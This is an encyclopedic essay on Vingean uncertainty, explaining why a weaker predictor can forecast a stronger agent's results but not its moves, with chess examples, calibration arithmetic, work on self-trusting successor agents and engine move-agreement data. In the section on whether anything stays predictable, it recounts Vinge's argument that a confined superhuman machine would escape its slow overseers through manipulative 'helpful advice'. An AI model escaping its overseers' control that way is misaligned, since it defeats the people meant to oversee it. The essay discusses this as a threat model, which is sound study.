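# Vingean uncertainty: predicting what a smarter agent will do and what it will achieve

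## What Vingean uncertainty is

Vingean uncertainty is the state of someone who, in trying to forecast an agent more capable than themselves, becomes less sure of what it will do next but more sure of where its actions will lead. The term comes from writing about advanced AI and is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, but the pattern is also common in everyday life. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the usual illustration in *Belief in Intelligence*, a blog post of October 2008. A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor has no idea which way the car will go at each junction, but is sure it will reach the airport. If the friend lived in another district, every turn might differ, but the visitor would still expect to arrive.

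Yudkowsky found this odd because the visitor's model of the drive gives the end and nothing in between, and does not even need the starting point. An astronomer, by contrast, predicts where the planets will be by taking their present positions and running a model forward step by step. Some predictions can skip the steps. If a coin on a table turns over once a minute, anyone can say which face will show after a hundred minutes without picturing the hundred turns, but the same rule also gives the face at the fortieth minute.

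An action forecast predicts a particular step that an agent takes, such as a turn at a junction, a move in chess, or a probability that an expert states. An outcome forecast predicts the class of end states that an agent brings about, such as "the car reaches the airport" or "White wins". Vingean uncertainty combines the claims that, as an agent's ability rises above that of the predictor (the human or machine making the forecast), action forecasts get worse and outcome forecasts get better. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. For instance, Vinge's Principle holds that anyone able to foresee a smarter agent's exact actions in a domain would already be as capable there, which supports only the claim about actions.

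The airport drive is an imperfect example, because the friend need not be cleverer than the visitor, only more familiar with the streets. Given a map and a traffic report, the visitor could probably guess most of the turns. A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* made a similar point about a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter saw nothing mysterious in this, because a control system picks whatever action will produce the set result, so the result holds steady while the actions vary with circumstances. That seems right, and it explains how anyone can predict an outcome without predicting the actions. It also shows that the pattern does not require a superior mind, since the householder could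 easily predict the switching with enough facts about the weather and the room.

A spectator at one of Garry Kasparov's chess games sees the same pieces as Kasparov and knows the same rules. In principle, the rules and the position determine which moves are best, but the spectator cannot work out this consequence of what they already know. A reasoner who knew every consequence of their own beliefs would have what philosophers call logical omniscience. No real reasoner has it, and Vingean uncertainty is about this gap, in which a predictor may have all the information and still be unable to do the thinking.

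Yudkowsky used chess to ask what it means to believe that one player is better than another. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky, a much weaker player than either, could only predict a move by looking for the best one he could find himself, so he would make the same guess for both men. His belief that Kasparov is stronger therefore doesn't affect his predictions of their moves. It affects the probability he gives to Kasparov winning, rather than drawing or losing, and the result of the game can prove him wrong. The example also shows that the difficulty of predicting actions depends as much on the predictor's ability as on the agent's. For a spectator far below both players, the difficulty has more or less levelled off, and further skill on the board changes only the outcome forecast. A strong grandmaster might well find Mr. G easier to predict than Kasparov.

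A predictor can be uncertain and still be calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI alignment, points out that if a chess program has 20 legal moves, a predictor who gives each of them 5 per cent is certain to be calibrated. But that forecast gives no reason to expect one move over another. A useful forecast has to assign more probability to some possibilities than to others, and the question in each case is whether a predictor can do this for actions, for outcomes, or for both.

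### Where the idea came from

Doubts about predicting what minds will come up with are older than AI. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what future knowledge will contain. Popper was writing about a society trying to predict its own discoveries, not a weaker mind trying to predict a stronger one. But he too left room for some prediction. He said his argument was compatible with theories, in economics for example, that predict certain developments under certain conditions.

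Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, applied the worry to machines in 1960, when he wrote that learning machines might develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". Yampolskiy (2019) uses the line as an epigraph in *Unpredictability of AI*. In that line, Wiener doesn't say whether the programmers could still predict what the strategies would achieve.

Vinge met the problem as a writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in *Analog* in 1966, and he thought the important sequel would have been about the first human being with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. In a passage quoted on Arbital, he recalled that he once tried something similar and that the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. The difficulty is that a novelist can easily write that a character outwits everybody, but has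 to think of her plan in order to describe it.

Vinge (1993) turned this into a claim about history in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had been the first to feel it, as "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations now reached the unknowable in the near future.

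The more hopeful half of the idea, that outcomes can be predictable even when actions are not, is Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky (2008) published "Expected Creative Surprises" on 24 October and "Belief in Intelligence" on 25 October. In the first post, which Yampolskiy quotes, he described a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" and denied that an intelligent agent's surprises are like noise. The Arbital page later named this combination Vingean uncertainty.

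### Whether anything stays predictable

The name is slightly misleading, because the idea contradicts Vinge on the main question. If extrapolation breaks down once there are minds greater than ours, as Vinge held, then nobody can say anything useful about what such minds will bring about. Arbital explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

Yampolskiy quotes two earlier objections to Vinge at length. In one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that superintelligences would be unpredictable. He thought a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization that spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several of them competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. He also argued, more boldly, that advanced technology would give superintelligences a great ability to make the world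 conform to their values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly what the world would come to look like. Since people would build the superintelligences, or might become them, he reasoned that people should be able to influence those values. Bostrom concluded that a fairly small number of hypotheses might cover the plausible futures, one for each set of values that influential people were likely to hold at the time.

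Michael Nielsen's reply was more cautious. He granted that predictions might become much less reliable, but thought it ridiculous to claim that no useful ones would remain. We could at least rule some things out, such as anything that would break the laws of physics. This approach tells us much less than Bostrom's argument would, but it doesn't require knowing a machine's goals.

Each reply depends on an assumption that needs its own support. Bostrom assumes that the machine will end up with its builders' values. If it doesn't, his hypotheses list the wrong values. Nielsen assumes that present physics is close to complete, and Yampolskiy cites arguments for and against this. The argument for it is that we understand chemistry well enough to expect that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The argument against it is that people in the tenth century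 could not have conceived of what people with the same kind of brain would do in the twentieth, which gives us some reason to doubt that ours is the first generation to know the real laws. The second argument seems stronger in fields such as human psychology, where much remains unknown, than in chemistry.

Vinge himself did not keep to the strict view. Later in the same essay he offered "best guesses" about the world after the Singularity, including that its minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow. He departed from the strict view more clearly when he argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. Imagine, he wrote, that you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge was confident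 in forecasting the outcome, escape, without forecasting the action, the specific advice, which on his own account he could not have predicted. He made this argument fifteen years before Yudkowsky's posts.

If Vinge's Principle is correct, people who design an agent smarter than themselves have to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, answered that the designers may still be able to predict the consequences of running an agent by inspecting its design. Yampolskiy himself concludes that, because of unpredictability, a perfectly safe AI will never be possible. He says no one can predict a smarter agent's specific actions precisely and consistently, but he allows that statistical predictions may beat chance.

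The claim about actions also has exceptions. According to Arbital, in a very simple and closed domain the predictor may already know the best play. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, and a perfect player will rarely surprise an adult who has learned the game. An agent can also be hard to predict without being smarter, so surprise alone is poor evidence of superior ability. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between agent and predictor, but he also quotes a passage on cognitive uncontainability that counts against the rule. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when a predictor cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. A program that searches among options people find hard to handle could meet this condition while being less competent than a person overall.

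### What an outcome forecast needs

Yudkowsky lists what the visitor in the car has to believe to make the forecast: that the friend wants them to make the flight, is a good enough planner, and knows the city. The first belief concerns the friend's aim, and the other two concern ability. The chess example shows two more requirements that are easy to miss in the driving example: the result must be within reach from the start, and the predictor must describe it broadly enough. For convenience, this report groups the requirements into four conditions (a known aim, enough ability, a reachable result, and a broad enough description), though neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital's contributors set them out in that form.

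The rules of chess specify the players' goal, which is one reason chess is an easy example. Elsewhere the predictor usually has to infer the goal. One method Arbital describes is to look at what an agent's past actions have led to. If a compact description fits those results, it may be the agent's goal, and the predictor can expect similar results in the future. Arbital also suggests that a predictor can sometimes predict something about an agent without knowing its goal, because many different goals call for the same means (instrumental convergence). Still, the prediction that the car will reach the airport depends on the friend not secretly wanting the visitor to stay another night.

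A predictor can establish that an agent has an ability without understanding that ability. The visitor can credit the friend with knowing the city even if the visitor knows none of its streets. Kasparov's record shows that he beats ordinary masters, whether or not anyone can explain how. But the ability has to be enough for the task, which in a contest means enough to beat the opponent. The skill that makes Kasparov likely to beat Mr. G would be much weaker evidence that he would beat an equal.

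Reach depends on the situation, not the agent. If Kasparov has already lost most of his pieces, a competent opponent will probably beat him, however well he plays from there. The airport example also depends on reach. Yudkowsky says that he does not need to know where in the city the drive begins, which is true because every house in the city is near enough to the airport. If the friend lived a day's drive away and the flight left in an hour, no amount of planning would get the friend there in time.

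The last condition, breadth, lets a weaker predictor foresee the outcome. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions, including those in games that end by resignation, which Yudkowsky counts as a move that leads to a lost position. Nobody in the audience could name the exact position in which the game will end. In a rough parallel from physics, Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, studied simple simulated systems whose detailed behaviour nobody can work out except by running them step by step. They found that some of these systems become predictable when one ignores the small-scale detail.

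But a predictor can be confident in a forecast only because it covers almost every outcome. In the discussion under *Belief in Intelligence*, one commenter remarked that to be 99.9999 per cent sure of a result in a class that contains 99.9999 per cent of all possible states is to know nothing. The class has to leave out enough that the forecast could fail. A broad forecast also omits how the result is reached, which matters more outside games. Yampolskiy observes that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and he thinks that the great majority of them are unsafe, most with harmful side effects. A forecast that the car will reach the airport is correct whether the friend drives carefully or runs down a cyclist on the way. A chess spectator can ignore the route because only the result counts, but a passenger might care about it a good deal.

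## Deep Blue and a player that moves at random

The argument for Vinge's Principle is easiest to follow in chess. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat Kasparov, then world champion, in a 1997 match. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues, roughly, that if a club player could name Deep Blue's move in any position, she could play that move on every turn and win as often as Deep Blue does. She doesn't win that often, so there must be positions in which she cannot name the move.

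A player who could predict every move Deep Blue makes would play at least as well as Deep Blue. Playing that well would not be enough to predict every move, though, because many positions offer several good moves and two equally strong players will often choose differently. Yudkowsky applied the argument to himself and Kasparov, and said that he would have to be superhuman to predict Kasparov's exact moves. Kasparov sometimes makes mistakes, and to predict those too, Yudkowsky would need to model how Kasparov thinks, which is more a problem of psychology than of chess.

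### What the proof rules out

Yampolskiy states the argument as a proof by contradiction and applies it to superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition no person is that smart, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

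How much the proof rules out depends on what "accurately" means. The 2020 journal version has a more explicit title, which refers to the impossibility of accurately predicting *all* actions of a smarter agent. Someone who predicts only most of them does not make all the same decisions, so no contradiction arises. If the club player could predict 99 per cent of Deep Blue's moves, with her misses scattered at random, she would get every move right in about two-thirds of 40-move games (0.99^40 is about 67 per cent). The proof allows this, and Yampolskiy grants that partial prediction is possible. He gives no figure for how accurate such prediction can be, but researchers have measured it for modern chess engines.

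Even a very weak player can predict something about a much stronger player's moves. Yudkowsky estimated that he played about two games a year, yet he could say that Kasparov was more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn two squares than by advancing the pawn in front of his king's knight. He could also say that Kasparov would not allow checkmate on the next turn if he had any alternative. He was less sure that Kasparov would never leave his queen where an opponent could take it, because Kasparov might have a reason for the sacrifice that Yudkowsky had missed.

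The proof also leaves out prediction by running a copy of the program. A commenter on Arbital's page asked whether people could predict Deep Blue's move by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. In principle they could, but if the program examines 100 million positions a second and a person examines one, each second of the program's search would take the person about three years. A second computer could do the calculations at once, which is presumably why Arbital says only that programmers give up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". The copying argument still holds in a sense, since a club player using a copy of Deep Blue does play as well as Deep Blue. But she also knows its move in advance, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

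The impossibility results that Yampolskiy cites from computer science do not close this gap. By Rice's theorem, no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, but a chess program that always stops and returns a move is a much easier case. Wolfram's computational irreducibility concerns programs whose complex behaviour nobody can predict without running them, but someone can still run them. The more serious limit is practical, because a copy needs the same inputs as the original. The club player can run a copy to learn Deep Blue's reply to the current position, but to learn its reply ten moves later she also needs to know the opponent's moves in between. Outside games, the inputs include whatever happens in the world in the meantime, which nobody can give to a copy beforehand.

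Yampolskiy's proof lacks the exception that Arbital makes for very simple games, and it needs one. An adult who has learned noughts and crosses could foresee many of a superintelligence's moves without being nearly as smart. So the step from "makes the same decisions" to "is as smart" is sound only if the decisions include those that show the superintelligence's superiority. The exception applies only if the predictor knows the best play. Computers have solved draughts, but that doesn't help a person who can't remember the solution. Even a predictor with complete knowledge may find several moves equally good. Every opening square in noughts and crosses leads to a draw if both sides then play well, so the adult can't be sure which of the nine a perfect player will take.

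We can conclude from this argument only that, in a complicated game, a weaker predictor without a copy of the agent will score below 100 per cent, not how far below or whether the score falls steadily as the agent improves. A beginner might well be harder for the club player to predict than a master, because beginners overlook things in ways that are difficult to guess, whereas a master will at least recapture a piece when that is the only sensible move. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, therefore needs separate evidence. He suggests measuring surprise by the difference between a predictor's beliefs before and after an observation, known as Bayesian surprise. This seems a reasonable measure of how much a move changes someone's mind, but it doesn't record whether the news was good or bad.

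### The same forecast for every move

To separate the two kinds of forecast, Yudkowsky imagined an opponent that moves at random, with probabilities set by his own guesses about Kasparov. Arbital's version replaces Kasparov with Deep Blue and calls the random player RandomBlue. On each of RandomBlue's turns, the club player gives every legal move the probability she thinks Deep Blue would play it, and a computer draws a move at random with those probabilities. Suppose that in one position she gives 60 per cent to a natural move, spreads 35 per cent over some reasonable alternatives, and gives 5 per cent to a strange-looking queen sacrifice. RandomBlue will then play the sacrifice one time in twenty. Her forecast for RandomBlue's next move is always the same as her forecast for Deep Blue's.

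She expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue's moves draw only on her knowledge of chess, and it uses that knowledge poorly. She always plays the best move she can see, while RandomBlue plays that move only as often as she thought Deep Blue would. Yudkowsky concluded that the randomised Kasparov would play far worse than Yudkowsky himself.

Small probabilities of a blunder add up over a game. Suppose that in each of 40 positions the club player assigns a 5 per cent probability to a losing move. RandomBlue avoids losing moves in any one of these positions with probability 0.95 and, because it draws each move independently, in all 40 with probability 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. On average it plays two losing moves, and by the fourteenth position it is more likely than not to have played its first. She won't punish every one, but she will get plenty of chances. Deep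 Blue searches further ahead than she does and almost always avoids such moves. Even if she assigned losing moves a probability of only 1 per cent in each position, RandomBlue would still play at least one in about a third of games.

She gives the losing move a 5 per cent probability because she doesn't know it loses. It looks bad to her, but so would a brilliant sacrifice whose point she had missed, and Deep Blue may have found one. RandomBlue plays the move only by chance, not because it has found a sacrifice.

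### How the forecasts can be calibrated

Her forecasts can still be calibrated, even though she expected Deep Blue to play about two of the 5 per cent moves in those 40 positions and it played none. Calibration concerns every move to which she gave 5 per cent, including the good ones. Suppose that over a long series of games there are 800 such moves, of which 760 lose and 40 are the best on the board, and she cannot tell which are which. Deep Blue plays only the 40 best moves. Since 40 is 5 per cent of 800, her forecasts are calibrated. RandomBlue also plays about 40 of the 800, but about 38 of those lose and only about two are the best on the board.

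| Moves she rated at 5 per cent | Number | Deep Blue plays | RandomBlue plays, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing moves | 760 | 0 | 38 |
| Best moves | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 800 | 40 | 40 |

These figures are invented, and real positions would not divide so neatly, but they show how her forecasts can come true equally often for two players even when one plays far better. Counting how many of her 5 per cent moves occurred would not distinguish Deep Blue from RandomBlue. The players differ in which of those moves they make, and her forecasts contain no information about that.

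It is still odd to give two players the same probabilities for every move but different probabilities of winning, since the moves determine the result. In principle, she could calculate Deep Blue's chance of winning from her own forecasts by multiplying the probabilities of all the moves in each possible game that Deep Blue wins, then adding up the products. But if she gives both players the same probabilities at every point in every possible game, the same calculation gives RandomBlue's chance of winning. Strictly speaking, her beliefs contradict each other, because her forecasts for the moves imply that Deep Blue will probably lose to her, and she is confident that it will win.

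She can hold both beliefs only because she cannot do the calculation. With 20 legal moves on each of 40 turns, there are about 10^52 sequences even without counting the other player's replies. A logically omniscient reasoner would know at once which of the 800 moves lose. It would assign almost no probability to Deep Blue playing them, so its forecasts for the moves would agree with its forecast for the game. A player that drew its moves from these better forecasts would hardly ever blunder, so the gap between Deep Blue and RandomBlue would disappear.

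Standard probability theory can't represent the club player's uncertainty, because it assumes logical omniscience. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a box with a complicated contraption inside. Under the standard theory, a reasoner who knows exactly which contraption is in the box also knows where a ball dropped into it will come out.

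In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that for a logically omniscient reasoner, knowing that an agent will choose rationally amounts to knowing which optimal policy it will follow. The club player, however, can learn from Deep Blue's results against strong opponents that it plays well, without learning any of its future moves. When those results conflict with what her forecasts of its moves imply, she is right to trust the results, because she knows that her forecasts leave out much of what Deep Blue can calculate.

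Someone who could do the calculation could exploit her inconsistency by offering her bets on the moves and on the result, each at odds she thought fair, that together would lose her money whatever happened. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that people facing a better-informed opponent should refuse some bets, as traders do in markets where the other side may know more. Yudkowsky replied that they would then also turn down combinations of bets that were certain to make money. He accepted that no real agent has the computing power to avoid every such loss.

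### What she learns from an unlikely move

Suppose the club player sees her opponent make a move to which she gave a 5 per cent probability. If the opponent is Deep Blue, then in the invented figures the move is always one of the 40 best. If it is RandomBlue, the move loses 38 times out of 40. She is equally surprised in both cases, since she gave the move the same probability, but she should become more pessimistic about her game if she is playing Deep Blue and more optimistic if she is playing RandomBlue.

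Arbital explains the first reaction by the way Deep Blue chooses its moves. The program estimates its chances of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. When it plays the queen sacrifice, the club player learns that it rated the sacrifice above every other move, including the one she thought most likely. If there were 20 legal moves, she could have undervalued the sacrifice or overvalued the other 19. Undervaluing one move is usually more plausible, so she raises her opinion of the sacrifice and of Deep Blue's chances.

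RandomBlue's choice gives her no such evidence. The computer drew the move from her own probabilities without evaluating the position. She therefore has no reason to think better of a move that looked bad to her, and it probably is bad.

The inference about Deep Blue can fail. Sometimes all the normal moves lose, for reasons the club player has missed, and Deep Blue gives up its queen because every alternative is worse. The surprising move then means that her position is better than she thought. Arbital allows for this by saying only that we should *mostly* expect an unexpected move to be unexpectedly good. The inference also assumes that the program is working properly, which matters a lot when interpreting AlphaGo's surprising moves against Lee Sedol.

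### Readers' objections

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought he made too much of calibration. Like Arbital, he had pointed out that giving every legal move the same probability guarantees calibration, and one commenter called this facile. Another imagined a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. A forecaster who knows about the bias but gives heads and tails 50 per cent each is calibrated, because half of those forecasts come true. Changing the figures to 49.9 for heads and 50.1 for tails makes the calibration terrible, although the forecast has hardly changed.

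A third reader proposed a measure without this jump. It compares how surprised forecasters are by what happens with how surprised they expected to be. Less probable events count as more surprising. The two coin forecasts score almost the same on this measure. But forecasters who spread their probabilities evenly still get a perfect score, so calibration measured this way still doesn't test knowledge. Yudkowsky had not claimed that calibration did. He compared two people who each answer ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90 per cent sure of every answer and gets one wrong, and the other is 80 per cent sure and gets two wrong. Both are calibrated, but the first is better at telling true answers from false ones, an ability he called discrimination.

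The readers were right about calibration, but this doesn't weaken the argument about RandomBlue. If the club player gives every legal move the same probability, RandomBlue picks its moves at random from the legal ones, and she will beat it even more easily. RandomBlue improves as her forecasts improve, and if she could predict each of Deep Blue's moves with certainty, it would play exactly as Deep Blue does. In that case the thought experiment becomes the copying argument for Vinge's Principle again. One commenter asked about a case in between, in which Kasparov supplies the probabilities for his own moves. The commenter noted that if Kasparov could solve chess, he and his randomised double would be equally strong. Short of that, another reader expected Kasparov to win because the double would occasionally make mistakes.

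A harder objection, raised by one reader, concerns an opponent that picks uniformly at random from the legal moves. You can't predict its next move, but you can be fairly sure that you will win, and you become surer as its moves get more absurd. The reader is right, so unpredictable moves with a predictable result are not enough to show that an opponent is clever.

But the two forecasts of the result have different grounds. The club player can work out that the random player will lose from her forecasts of its moves, for example by playing out a number of games with random moves for one side. She cannot work out that Deep Blue will win from her forecasts of its moves, which, as the calculation showed, imply the opposite. The result also depends on a different player in each game. Deep Blue brings about its own victory, but in the game against the random player, the club player is the one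 with a known aim and enough ability to achieve it. If a second random player took her place in that game, nobody could confidently predict the winner, whereas Deep Blue would still be expected to beat another club player.

Other readers doubted that the randomised player would blunder at all. Yudkowsky had written that it might sometimes open by moving the pawn in front of the king's knight forward two squares, which the real Kasparov would never do. One commenter replied that a forecaster who was sure of this would give the move almost no probability, so the computer would almost never play it. Yudkowsky's "never" was too strong. But the forecaster can only rule out moves she knows to be bad, and most of the damage in the 40-move example comes from moves she could not rule out.

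She could improve RandomBlue by having the computer always play the move she thinks Deep Blue is most likely to make. But as Yudkowsky said of his own guesses, a weak player's best guess at a strong player's move is the best move the weak player can find. The improved RandomBlue would therefore play about as well as she does and would still lose to Deep Blue.

One commenter suspected that the random player's weakness came from drawing one move at a time, which might lead it to begin one plan and then switch to another. A second commenter answered that most chess engines carry no plan over from one turn to the next and still compete with the best human players. That seems a good answer, because the club player assigns new probabilities in each position and should give a low one to a move that made sense only as part of an abandoned plan.

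### Knowing the aim without the moves

Deep Blue's designers could not predict its exact moves either, but they knew what it was trying to do. A chess program of this type lists its legal moves, the possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end of each sequence and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Arbital notes that the programmers could reason about this search and reach a justified, if abstract, belief that Deep Blue was trying to win. If they had reversed the sign of every score, they could have predicted equally well that it would try to lose.

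Soares and Fallenstein recall an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no particular move follows from a chess position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised method of play in terms of branching sequences of moves. A machine following such a method would need only a rule for choosing among moves, and its designers could understand the rule without knowing which move the machine would make in every position.

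Knowing that Deep Blue was trying to win was not enough to predict that it would. Yampolskiy writes that the developers of Deep Blue, and of the later game-playing systems Watson and AlphaZero, could predict only that their systems would try to win, and adds that they did win. But an earlier version of Deep Blue also tried to win, in 1996, and lost its match against Kasparov. People had to see the program play to find out whether it was good enough.

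In the formal version of the problem, the designer is a program that builds a more capable successor. It must trust the successor to pursue the designer's goals without predicting exactly what the successor will do, a requirement Demski and Garrabrant call Vingean reflection. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied designers that approve successors similar to themselves. A designer that relies on formal proof may refer to the successor's actions only under a quantifier such as "for every action". It can't assume that the successor will take a particular action, but it can show that the successor will prove any action safe before taking it.

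To conclude that the action is safe, the designer must also trust the successor's proofs. If both use the same logic, the designer has to prove that whatever its own logic proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this. In any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a proof that "if P is provable, then P is true" yields a proof of P itself. A designer that could prove that implication for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Trust without proof is also dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that postpone a task forever because they always expect to do it later.

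*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches proofs that certain agents would have no reason to modify themselves. In one proof, the agent chooses all its future actions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a choice it hasn't foreseen. Another proof allows for unforeseen choices but assumes that the agent's separate decisions fit together well, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

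## Chess engines: how well moves and results can be predicted

The arithmetic for Deep Blue and RandomBlue used invented figures, but real data from chess are also available. Ratings predict the results of games, and researchers have compared millions of moves by human players with the moves that strong programs would have made. The game results support the claim about outcomes fairly well, while the evidence from moves supports the claim about actions for some predictors and contradicts it for others.

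### Ratings and results

Most chess organisations measure skill with Elo ratings. A rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it rises further after a win over a much stronger opponent. Regan (2015), in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, points out that the number has no absolute meaning and that only differences between ratings matter. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

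1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal players expect 0.50 each, a player 400 points ahead expects 0.91, and a player 800 points ahead expects 0.99. If we ignore draws, these are the probabilities of winning, and we can measure the uncertainty about the winner in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It falls from 1 bit for equal players to 0.44 at a gap of 400 points and 0.08 at 800.

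So if a player improves while the opponent stays the same, the result becomes easier to forecast once the player is the stronger of the two. But the formula contains only the two players' ratings, so the forecast depends on the gap between them and not on whether either player is better than the predictor. Someone who has never learned the rules can look up the ratings and make the same forecast as a grandmaster. The formula is also symmetrical, so a loss by a player rated 800 points below the opponent is as predictable as a win by a player rated 800 points above.

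Draws make single games less predictable than these figures suggest. In an earlier talk, *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, Regan (2012) imagined himself, rated 2400, facing an opponent rated 2600. He might lose 60 per cent of the games, draw 30 per cent and win 10 per cent, which gives him an expected score of 0.25. The uncertainty about each result is about 1.3 bits, more than for a coin toss. Over a twelve-game match, however, he put his chance of winning at perhaps under 1 per cent, if the games vary at random. The stronger player is therefore much more likely to win the match than to win the next game.

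The gap between people and chess programs, which players call engines, is larger still. In 2015 Regan put the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at a rating of 2850 and reported that programs on ordinary desktop computers reached 3200 on every rating list and 3380 on one. If we take the highest figure at face value, the gap was 530 points and the program's expected score against Carlsen was about 0.95. Engines have improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stockfish, which most people consider the strongest engine, gained around 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17.

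Strictly speaking, engine ratings and human ratings are not directly comparable, because engines earn theirs mainly against other engines and people earn theirs against people. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change the forecasts for games between engines, but it would widen the apparent gap to Carlsen. Engines are clearly stronger than he is. Their exact expected score against him is much less certain, but at such a large gap this uncertainty hardly affects the forecast.

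### How often people play the engine's move

Move agreement is the share of positions in which two players, or a player and a model, choose the same move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured it for human players and two engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, much as Deep Blue did. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

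The researchers took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and sorted them into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. They drew 10,000 games from each band and left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band, and in each one they compared the engine's choice with the move the person had played.

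Stockfish chose the move the human played in 33 to 41 per cent of positions, depending on how deeply it searched and the player's rating. The strongest version of Leela reached 46 per cent at most. A random guess among 20 legal moves would be right 5 per cent of the time. Stockfish matched stronger players more often, and at its deepest setting the gap between players rated 1900 and those rated 1100 was about five percentage points. One intermediate version of Leela matched 40 per cent of moves at every rating level.

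If Stockfish chooses the same move as players rated 1900 in 41 per cent of positions, then those players would guess its move correctly just as often in the same positions by asking themselves what they would play. Yudkowsky described this method for guessing Kasparov's moves. The data therefore give a rough estimate of how well people can predict a much stronger agent, although nobody in the experiment was trying to do so.

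The estimate has some weaknesses. Each band has different positions, so the higher figure for the 1900 band may partly reflect easier positions. All the positions come from games between people, and an engine's own games might lead to positions that people find stranger. A person trying to guess the engine's move without a clock running might also do better than the same person playing a fast game.

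A high rate of agreement can also come from moves that anyone would find. During the 2006 world championship match, the opposing camp used such a rate to accuse Vladimir Kramnik of getting help from a computer. Regan checked the game and found that Kramnik had matched the engine Fritz on 29 of his last 32 moves. But 21 of those moves were completely forced, and in five more positions several moves tied for best. Of the other six, four matched and two were clear mistakes, which Regan considered indistinguishable from chance. By the same reasoning, 41 per cent agreement doesn't mean that an amateur foresees 41 per cent of an engine's difficult decisions.

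### Stronger engines are not always harder to guess

People's agreement with an engine mostly rose as the engine got stronger, so an agent's actions do not always become less predictable when it improves. Players rated 1900 agreed with Stockfish in 35.4 per cent of positions when it searched to a depth of five, and in 41.1 per cent when it searched to a depth of fifteen. The weakest version of Leela, taken from early in its training, matched each band of players at most 26.3 per cent of the time. Such an early version plays close to randomly, which makes it both weak and hard to predict.

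McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained neural networks, called Maia, to predict human moves instead of finding the best ones. Each network learned from 12 million games at a single rating level, so Maia 1100 can stand in for a weak player and Maia 1900 for a fairly strong amateur. The researchers compared all their models on the same positions, which avoids the problem of each rating band having its own positions. The table gives the percentage of positions in which each Maia model chose the same move as an engine. The numbers after Leela's name are the project's internal ratings, which aren't comparable with human ratings.

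| Engine | Agreement with Maia 1100 | Agreement with Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 32 | 28 |
| Leela 1600 | 39 | 36 |
| Leela 2200 | 48 | 45 |
| Leela 3200 | 57 | 63 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 38 | 40 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 42 | 46 |

Both Maia models agree more with Leela as it improves. Maia 1100 predicts the weak versions of Leela better than Maia 1900 does, but the reverse is true for the strongest. The agreement rates are higher than those for real players because a Maia model always gives the most likely human move, without an individual's lapses.

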